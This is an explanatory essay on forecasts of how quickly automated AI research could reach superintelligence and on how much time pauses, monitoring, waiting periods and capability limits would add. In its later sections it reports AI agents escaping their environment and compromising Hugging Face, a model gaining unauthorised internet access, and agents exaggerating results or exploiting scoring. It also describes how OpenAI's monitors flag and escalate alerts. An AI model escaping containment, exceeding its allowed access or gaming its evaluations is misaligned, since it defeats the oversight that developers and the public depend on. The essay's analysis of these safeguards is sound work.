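In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled the pace. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. METR also read the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate of the speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested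 that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the same week, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed that second threshold.

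The second condition looks satisfied, since it requires only a plausible attribution to AI. The first is less certain, because METR compared the past year with an average over 19 months, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. Those 19 months began before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and Epoch found that progress was much faster afterwards. If Anthropic's fastest sustained pace during those months was 20% above the average, the main estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

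But the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects. Anthropic would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect one, because the measured pace is close to double, more capable models are already in use inside the company, and no obstacle is apparent. Cotra's reading of the policy as written is therefore probably right, even if the company's models hadn't quite doubled their pace of improvement by October.

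## Forecasts of the time from automated research to superintelligence

In the two weeks after METR reported that Anthropic's pace had about doubled, several forecasters moved their dates for superintelligence earlier. Each date includes both the time until AI research is automated and the time from then to superintelligence.

Some well-known forecasts cover only when AI research will be automated. In *Import AI 455* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, meaning a system that could plausibly build its own successor. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives his figure for 2027 as 30% and adds that he argues mainly from benchmark trends. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he describes a system that a person could tell to make a better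 version of itself and that would do so without help. His percentages don't cover how long such a system would take to build each successor, which could be two months or two years.

### Forethought's simulation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates progress from the point when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast as a person. It does not forecast when that will happen. The replacement immediately multiplies research labour by 900. The simulation assumes that the stock of chips stays fixed and that nobody pauses to check whether the work is safe or legal.

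Three inputs do most of the work, and Forethought gives each a range:

- **Initial speed-up:** Software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- **Returns to research (r):** The range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This gives progress about a 60% chance of accelerating after the initial jump.
- **Distance to the limits:** Software can improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before no further progress is possible.

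Forethought's median estimate is that 900 times the labour would make progress eight times as fast. In its formula, experiments matter as much as thinking, and researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Thirty times as many researchers therefore make progress 2.8 times as fast, and thirty times the thinking speed multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15. Forethought chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

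For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, Forethought also asked AI researchers to imagine this situation. They guessed that overall progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast, and expected computing power for experiments to be a bottleneck.

Forethought's median for r starts from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. Adjustments much like those in Forethought's earlier work raise it to about 4 and then lower it to 1.7. Forethought then lowers it to 1.2 because returns will probably have worsened by 2030. These adjustments are larger than the gap between the final figure and the threshold of 1, so the 60% rests mostly on judgement.

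The distance to the limits is even more speculative. Forethought supposes that training the first system takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore gain about four orders of magnitude, give or take two. Forethought guesses that a further four to ten orders of magnitude are possible, because people see few examples, spend little of their time studying AI, and often learn from poor material.

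The simulation advances one software doubling at a time. If a doubling takes Dᵢ, the next one takes

Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ × 2^(p(1/rᵢ − 1))

where p describes how strongly the pace responds to extra research labour and ranges from 0.15 to 0.6. Forethought assumes that software, measured by how much research labour it can supply, has recently doubled every three months. With the median speed-up, the first doubling takes about 11 days. After each doubling r falls slightly, and it reaches zero at the limit. Even a run that begins by accelerating must therefore slow down eventually.

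Forethought ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn from these ranges:

| Progress, in years at the recent rate | Fits within one year | Fits within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Forethought advises against trusting more than one significant figure in its estimates, so it usually writes "about 60%" and "about 20%". Its years of progress include gains from both software and chips. It assumes that software has supplied half of recent progress, so matching three years of overall progress through software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

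Three years of progress can therefore fit into one if a company makes software progress six times as fast and sustains that pace, with no further acceleration. About 60% of the range for the initial speed-up lies above six. Someone could therefore accept Forethought's main result while doubting that AI progress would keep speeding itself up, provided that it doesn't slow down soon after the initial jump.

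### What moves the result most

The next table shows how much progress occurs in the first year when one input takes its lowest or highest value and the others stay at their medians. With every input at its median, about four years' worth of progress occurs in that year.

| Input | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (0.4 to 3.6) | about 1 year | about 11 years |
| Initial speed-up (2 to 32) | about 1 year | about 6.5 years |
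| Distance to the limits (6 to 16 orders of magnitude) | about 3 years | about 5 years |

Returns to research have the largest effect on the results. At the highest value, software comes close to its limit within about three months. At the lowest, even a 32-fold initial speed-up produces less than two years of progress, because each doubling takes much longer than the last. The distance to the limits has little effect on a typical run, but it can rule out the most extreme outcomes. In 40% of the range, the limits are less than ten years of progress away at the recent pace of about one order of magnitude a year, so no speed-up can fit ten years of progress into one year.

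Making the simulation more realistic doesn't change the main result much. Allowing time for retraining raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 17% to 19%. The chance rises to 32% when AI speeds up research gradually instead of all at once, but Forethought thinks the increase is because that version also used more optimistic values for the returns and the limits.

The output is an amount of progress, so a forecast of superintelligence also needs an assumption about how much more capable that progress would make AI. Forethought points out that three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT. Three more years of progress, starting from systems as good as top experts at AI research, would produce AI that is significantly superhuman in many fields. Using an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, Forethought imagines six years of progress turning 30,000 expert-level AI researchers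 into 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking four times as fast as before.

With every input at its median, three years of ordinary progress take seven or eight months, but six years of it take about two and a half years, because software is by then approaching its limits. Whether superintelligence arrives within a year of automated research therefore depends on how many years of ordinary progress it requires, which nobody knows. New chips would shorten both times.

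Tom Davidson's 2023 model included growing spending on chips, research into better hardware, and the years in which AI can do only part of the work. The 2025 simulation leaves these out to examine software more closely. Its explosions are slower than those in some older forecasts. In 2014 Bostrom thought the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence could plausibly take days or weeks, whereas Forethought doesn't expect even 30 years of progress in one year unless a very different kind of AI replaces today's methods.

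### A fast year without an explosion

Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* credits Greenblatt with the point that automating AI research would speed up progress even if no explosion followed. Suppose each 1% improvement in software lets AI researchers find a further two thirds of 1%, which leads to another four ninths of 1%, and so on. The total is 3%, so the feedback makes progress three times as fast. But the pace then stays constant, because each improvement leads to a smaller one.

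New chips would add to this, since a company could use them to run more AI researchers and to train smarter ones. If the supply of research labour from outside the loop grows twice as fast as before, and thinking and experiments matter equally, inputs grow 1.5 times as fast. Multiplying that by three makes software progress 4.5 times as fast. If software normally supplies half of overall progress, overall progress would be a little under three times as fast, close to the two- to threefold speed-up that Davidson expects.

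Greenblatt cites a run of another model, by the AI Futures Project, that narrowly misses an explosion. In that run, the year after full automation still contains a little over two years of progress, and AI goes from taking over AI research to outperforming top experts at virtually everything in a bit less than a year. On this view, the interval between automation and superintelligence can be short even if r isn't above 1, as long as the two milestones are only about two years of ordinary progress apart.

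Automating research might also bring no speed-up at all, because today's models acquire their deepest skills in training. An AI researcher might think very quickly, but only its successor could master anything really new. Research would then advance at the speed of training runs, however many copies of the AI a company ran. This argument would be much weaker if AI found a way to learn new skills quickly while working, which is one of the first problems a company would give it.

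### Cotra's naive extrapolation

Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She starts from the estimate that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, and thinks it reasonable to expect this factor to keep growing as AI improves. Researchers who now do a year's work in a month would later need less than a month, and their faster work would improve the AI sooner.

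A simplified calculation shows how much depends on whether the speedup compounds. Anthropic made about two years of progress in the past year, twice the old pace. If the pace doubled again after every further two years' worth of progress, the next three two-year steps would take six months, three months and six weeks. The company would therefore make six years of progress in ten and a half months, and even if the doublings continued indefinitely, all the steps together would take one year. If the pace instead stayed at twice the old rate, the same six years of progress would take three years.

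The result is also very sensitive to the measured pace. If progress is now m times as fast as it used to be, the series adds up to 1/(m − 1) years. METR considered values of m from 1.3 to 3 plausible. The total is about three years and four months if m is 1.3, and six months if m is 3.

The extrapolation is naive. It treats a single doubling, which AI only partly caused, as the start of a regular pattern. It ignores shortages of chips and rounds that can't get any shorter. It also holds only if AI's contribution grows faster than ideas get harder to find. METR found no obstacle in the coming year, which makes the extrapolation harder to dismiss, but reaching infinity after 12 months would require the trend to continue far beyond anything METR examined.

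### The AI Futures Project

Five days after METR's assessment, the group that wrote the scenario AI 2027 changed its forecasts dramatically. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use two milestones:

- A **superhuman AI researcher** is good enough that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than the reverse.
- A **top-expert-dominating AI** is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, which is almost the definition of superintelligence.

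All of the forecasters now think that the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a lot. They give a 35–65% chance that the top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance that even the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

Their main model follows AI as it automates first coding and then "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments. It then simulates how automated research speeds up further progress. The team used to estimate when coding would be automated by extrapolating METR's time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said they now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles.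 For example, if AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the remainder is 0.5. Two doublings raise it to 2, which makes programmers three times as fast as they would be without AI.

For the November forecast, they discarded every simulated run that didn't match the 1.7-fold AI-driven speed-up they inferred from METR's report. They also tried several simpler methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
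|---|---|
| Main model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the extra research speed-up from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the shares of Anthropic's research at different levels of automation | late 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic employees' own estimates of their speed-up | mid-2028 |

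The earliest date is the least reliable. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive ones, the modelled chance of a speed-up this large by November had been less than 4%. The February median therefore comes from a small set of unusual runs, many of which may match the speed-up for the wrong reasons. Requiring the runs to also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May moves the predicted dates later. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

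The straight-line method is more robust in one respect, because it assumes no further acceleration and still gives a date in 2027. But nearly all the methods use data about one company, Anthropic, often from its own staff. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, since a mistake about Anthropic's pace would affect most of them. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolated the same data on Anthropic's automation and also found nearly full automation plausible by the end of 2027.

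The two probabilities also indicate how long a gap the team expects between its milestones. Suppose a forecaster gives a 55% chance that the superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 and a 35% chance that the top-expert-dominating AI arrives by the end of that year. In about two thirds of the cases where the first milestone comes in 2027, the second follows before the year ends, so the typical gap would be a matter of months. Lifland and colleagues also cite a toy model of Davidson's in which superintelligence is about a year away if a software intelligence explosion happens.

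AI 2027 had a similarly short gap, with coding automated and superintelligence reached within 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the same sequence would take about a year and a half instead of one year, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. Forethought gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would be faster than the AI 2027 team's original median.

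The dates for automation have moved much more. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarter. The large revision in November was also mostly about when AI will take over research, so not all of it is evidence that the loop will be fast once it starts. Davidson also distinguishes when the loop starts from how fast it runs, and describes himself as less bullish than the AI Futures Project.

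### Christiano and Patel

Paul Christiano discussed his forecast on a podcast after giving talks in November 2026 (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the chance of superintelligence within one year at about a third if development continues on its present course without slowing down. That year runs from the podcast, so it includes any work remaining before AI research is automated. In that third of cases, getting from automated research to superintelligence would take well under a year.

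This is compatible with his earlier view, which allowed for a fast finish after a gradual start. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises the talks as a call to pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment improve. Christiano's one-third is therefore a forecast for a world without that pause.

The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, also changed his mind, because of how quickly AI learned to solve well-defined problems in mathematics. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects it by 2030, soon after AI becomes as good as the best people at AI research. He argues that persistence and a wide knowledge of existing ideas should be even more valuable in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies mainly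 want methods that work, while mathematicians care most about new concepts.

The comparison is good evidence that AI will find many improvements that people have overlooked. It is weaker evidence about timing, because a computer can check a proof quickly, while a company may need a long training run to find out whether a method works at scale. Patel's forecast partly allows for this, since it leaves up to three years for both automation and what follows.

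### Forecasters who expect a slower loop

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in late November. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives a 10–20% chance of a software explosion within the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil takes a software explosion to mean roughly ten years of progress in six months. His median date for full automation is 2040.

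Erdil accepts that better AI can use a fixed supply of chips and data more efficiently. He doubts that these gains would continue for many orders of magnitude, and thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence that they would. In 2025 he and Matthew Barnett were sceptical that an explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Forethought's median estimate of the distance to the limits is 11 orders of magnitude, although progress in its simulation slows long before reaching them. The two sides disagree partly because no one has observed returns to research over so large a range.

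Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He agrees with the AI Futures Project that AI able to do everything would follow soon after such a researcher. Naam expects fast progress but no runaway feedback, because he thinks the loop of AI improving AI is several times too weak to produce it.

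Even if the software loop stalls, progress could accelerate over a longer period, because AI could also design better chips and help build more of them. Forethought puts the chance that the chip-production loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 80%. That loop requires new factories and equipment, which take time to build, so it offers little support for a one-year forecast.

### What groups of researchers and forecasters expect

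The forecasters above chose to write about this subject, and many of them read and advise each other. Two studies collected forecasts from broader groups, but both date from 2025, before the recent acceleration.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were in academia, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Most expected AI to progress from helping with code to doing research on its own, but they disagreed about what would happen after that.

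Sixteen of the 25 people interviewed expressed doubts about explosive growth because of technical constraints, but only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement. Eleven mentioned computing power as a constraint and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Neither group is neutral. Company researchers see unreleased models and have seen earlier objections proved wrong, but their employers benefit when people expect rapid progress. Academics described a culture that rewards scepticism and makes it professionally risky to talk about an intelligence explosion.

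The study also can't show how common each view is among AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, sought out varied opinions, and recruited some through personal connections. One person developed the categories, and an AI model helped sort the answers.

For the other study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts in forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would take a threefold acceleration sustained for two years, or one extremely fast year.

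The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked both groups to suppose that AI did better than people on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. The experts did think a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

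There were only 18 participants, so replacing one or two of them could have changed these medians noticeably. The results are still useful because they separate the automation of research from its effect on the pace of progress. Some well-informed people did not expect progress to become three times as fast, even when they assumed that AI had become very good at research. The doubling measured at Anthropic came sooner than such forecasts would suggest, but it is short of the threefold acceleration in the question and concerns only one company.

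The table lists the periods forecasters expect. Some start when research is automated and others in November 2026, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

| Forecaster | Expected speed or length | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* | After automation, about 60% for at least 3 years of progress in one year and about 20% for at least 10 | Chips stay fixed, nobody pauses, and median returns are slightly above 1 |
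| Cotra | Superintelligence within a year of November 2026, as a naive extrapolation | The acceleration keeps compounding |
| Lifland and colleagues | Usually months from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything | Anthropic's recent pace continues or increases, with no deliberate slowdown |
| Greenblatt | A bit less than a year between the same two milestones, in a model run without an explosion | The milestones are about two years of ordinary progress apart |
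| Davidson | Progress two to three times as fast after automation; further acceleration could go either way | Chips may limit the speed-up later |
| Christiano, in Patel | One-third chance of superintelligence within a year of November 2026 | Development doesn't slow down |
| Patel | Superintelligence by 2030, soon after automation | AI research rewards the same abilities as well-defined mathematics |
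| Erdil, in Patel | 10–20% chance within three years of something like ten years of progress in six months | Feedback from software alone probably fizzles out early |
| Experts in METR's 2025 survey | 20% chance of a threefold acceleration over two years before 2029 | Includes the chance that automation doesn't arrive in time |
| Superforecasters in METR's 2025 survey | 8% chance of the same acceleration | Includes the chance that automation doesn't arrive in time |

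## How much time caution adds

Most forecasts of a fast loop assume that nobody slows it down on purpose, and the one-year argument further assumes that the team cares only about capability. A team that also wanted its system to be safe would have extra work to do, and some of that work would take time even if AI did most of it.

### Half as long again

Yudkowsky proposed a minimum for the delay in 2017. Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, which he wrote for a website of explanatory articles, compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every possible corner and builds a superintelligence that isn't aligned, meaning that it doesn't reliably do what its makers intend. The other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of building an aligned system. Yudkowsky's proposition is that the careful project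 takes at least 50% longer, or two years longer, whichever is less:

extra time ≥ min(T/2, 2 years)

T is the time the reckless project takes. The careful project takes longer by at least half of T or two years, whichever is less. The two figures are equal when T is four years. If T is one year, the careful project needs at least another six months. If T is six years, it needs at least another two years, for a total of at least eight.

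T covers a whole project, whereas the one-year argument covers only the time after a general learner exists. Suppose the reckless six-year project spends five years building the learner and one year running the loop. The careful team's loop still takes one year if the team does its two years of extra work before the learner exists, but three years if it does all of that work afterwards.

Much of the work Yudkowsky had in mind would fall inside the loop. The careful team has more to build, such as monitoring tools and perhaps a separate AI, trained on different data, to inspect the first. It tests for longer, and people have to approve important changes. It also gives up some fast methods, because it can't use an enormous neural network where people need to understand what the system is doing, and it lets the system optimise only the parts of itself that are small and safe enough. This last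 restriction matters most here, because the programmers must do work that a reckless team would leave to self-improvement.

He supported the figure with examples from other kinds of engineering. NASA has written some nearly bug-free code at 100 times the usual cost per line. He also thought surgeons would take at least 50% longer to operate on people than on equally complex plants if it were acceptable to kill a tenth of the plants.

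These examples make a delay likely, but they don't support 50% in particular. NASA's figure is a cost, which may not mean an equal delay, because a company with enough money can do some of its checking in parallel. Even the reckless project has to test its changes, so only some of the careful project's testing is extra. Leading companies also already take some precautions, so moving from current practice to careful practice should add less time than the proposition implies.

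The 50% figure may also be too low. If a safe system can't rely on today's opaque networks, a careful team would need a different technology, which could take many years to develop. One of Yudkowsky's main reasons for expecting a delay becomes much weaker, though, if people can monitor opaque networks well enough.

### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how much time caution adds. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the company's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two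 weeks on its latest models intended for release. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many jobs involving its new Astra models were waiting for more secure systems.

OpenAI paused a second time, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. During the pause, OpenAI decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

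Together the two pauses lasted about 25 days, or 7% of a year. They probably delayed progress by less than 25 days, because researchers could still analyse results, write code and run smaller experiments. The hold on the largest run may have delayed progress more than either pause.

The pauses show that a leading company can stop important training and restart it within two weeks. They are poor evidence about how long alignment takes, because OpenAI used the time mainly to improve containment and monitoring. In a post that Axios quotes, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". A pause would also sacrifice more progress in a faster loop. If research ran at ten times the ordinary pace, a two-week pause would lose 20 weeks of ordinary progress.

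Monitoring also adds continuing overhead, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models. If the same overhead applied to all of a company's computing, and research slowed in proportion, a year's work would take 14.4 months.

### When people have to check the work

OpenAI now reviews a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. Only the first review directly slows the loop, since a company can use a model in its research long before customers can. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes adding an earlier check, requiring researchers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

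A review of fixed length takes up a larger share of each round of self-improvement as the other work gets faster. Suppose research and training take 100 days and people then spend ten days checking the result. A team that does this check takes 10% longer per round than one that skips it. If AI cuts research and training to ten days, the team that checks takes twice as long per round, even though the check still takes ten days.

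People can check some things much faster than that. In OpenAI's monitoring system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more capable AI investigators, which are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't show that the alert is false within another 30 minutes, they should pause the activity. This should cause little delay while alerts are rare. But if agents did 100 times as much work and triggered as many alerts per task, staff would have 100 times as many to judge in the same half hour. The company would have to hire many more people, accept more pauses, or let AI make more of the decisions. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, which would save time but make people rely more on AI to check AI.

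### A waiting period in every round

In late November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after a new frontier model's training ends before using it in research on improving later models' capabilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could grow. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for the law.

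Older models can keep doing research during the wait, so the company loses less than the full period. If the new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of w days costs

w × (1 − 1/s) days

of work at the new pace. A model that speeds up research by 25% makes a 14-day wait cost less than three days, and one that doubles the pace makes it cost seven. The wait therefore costs most when a model is a large advance, which is also when people most need time to examine it.

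Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough once the loop takes off. Six waits would add at most 84 days, so he is right that they wouldn't change the schedule much. A 60-day wait would be more restrictive, because at most six generations a year could each contribute to the next.

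Anthropic has also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Amodei's main reasons, which were to improve the security of the model's weights (its learned connection strengths) and the quality of its alignment. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial", and over 100 staff are moving to safety work.

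The table shows what different kinds of caution would add to a year-long loop made up of three four-month rounds.

| Form of caution | Time added to the year |
|---|---|
| Two pauses as long as OpenAI's | up to 25 days |
| A 14-day wait in each round | up to 6 weeks |
| Monitoring that adds 20% to all computing | about 2.4 months |
| Yudkowsky's proposition | at least 6 months |
| A 60- to 90-day wait in each round | up to 6–9 months |

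### Limits on how capable a model may be

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed a different kind of restraint on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

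They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, following Pachocki's proposal of the week before. Its logarithm, the pre-training loss, is

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where N is the number of pieces of text in the test and each p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower values, so a limit would be a value that companies agree not to go below.

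A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on chips because it would also cover better algorithms, which lower the loss even if the number of chips stays the same. Much of the acceleration seems to come from using computing more efficiently, according to a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Companies might reach such a limit quickly. If they set it 0.1 below the loss of today's best model, OpenAI would take about four and a half years to reach it at the pace of 2022 to 2025. At the faster pace that Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, it would take less than eight months.

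Four days after the proposal, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing the company's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The loss describes a model before reinforcement learning begins, so a company at its limit could keep improving the same pre-trained model. The rapid rise in test scores since reasoning models appeared suggests that such improvement could be large. The limit would stop the slow rounds of pre-training but not the faster rounds of reinforcement learning.

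Companies would also need to agree on a test, because OpenAI measured its models on text from its own code, which other companies don't have. No one can estimate the delay in advance, because a company that reached the limit would have to wait until its safeguards were good enough.

### Keeping people in the research

Some researchers argue that keeping people involved need not slow research down. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, say companies should build AI to do research with people instead of trying to remove people as quickly as possible. They want developers to create tests and training data for research collaboration, from choosing problems to analysing errors, as developers have already done for coding. People and AI would learn from each other, and people could steer the research at each step.

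Weston and Foerster, who worked at Meta, claim that having people and AI do research together would be both safer and faster. They argue that AI isn't yet ready to improve itself fully and that people and AI are good at different things. This is plausible while AI lacks research judgement, although they present no experiment that compares the two approaches. It becomes less plausible as AI outpaces people in more areas, which they expect to happen. If people kept doing a tenth of the work at their present speed, research could never become more than ten times as fast, so a company that wanted speed above all would eventually have a reason to remove people from the work.

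### Whether restraint can last

Competition gives companies a similar reason to drop other precautions. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* warns that companies may become less careful if they believe they must "rush or fall behind". At present, waiting for more computing power slows every company. If software alone could produce rapid progress, a company that paused could fall far behind before its rivals needed any new chips.

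When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In September, Altman told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, expected agreement to be difficult. Scientific American reports that Anthropic has said a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show they had slowed. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggests that a good start may be domestic regulation, which could bind companies that wouldn't trust a voluntary agreement.

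Amodei believes competition can also spread good practice. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety policies, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the policy. Companies' positions can also change quickly. Anthropic announced its delay less than four months after saying in August that it didn't need to slow down. But a six-week delay is a small sacrifice compared with the one Yudkowsky thought necessary, and Amodei rules out stopping altogether, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

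Developers can stay cautious more easily when safety work also makes AI more useful. Weston and Foerster count training on human feedback, which Christiano helped develop while working on safety, among the advances that moved the whole field forward. Honesty would be especially valuable in a self-improvement loop, because agents that exaggerate their results or exploit the scoring, as several have done in experiments, can misdirect the next round. Even a reckless team would want to fix them, so the careful project would make up some of its extra time later. Waiting periods and long human reviews are less likely to save time, and they are the precautions a company would be most tempted to shorten if a rival were catching up.
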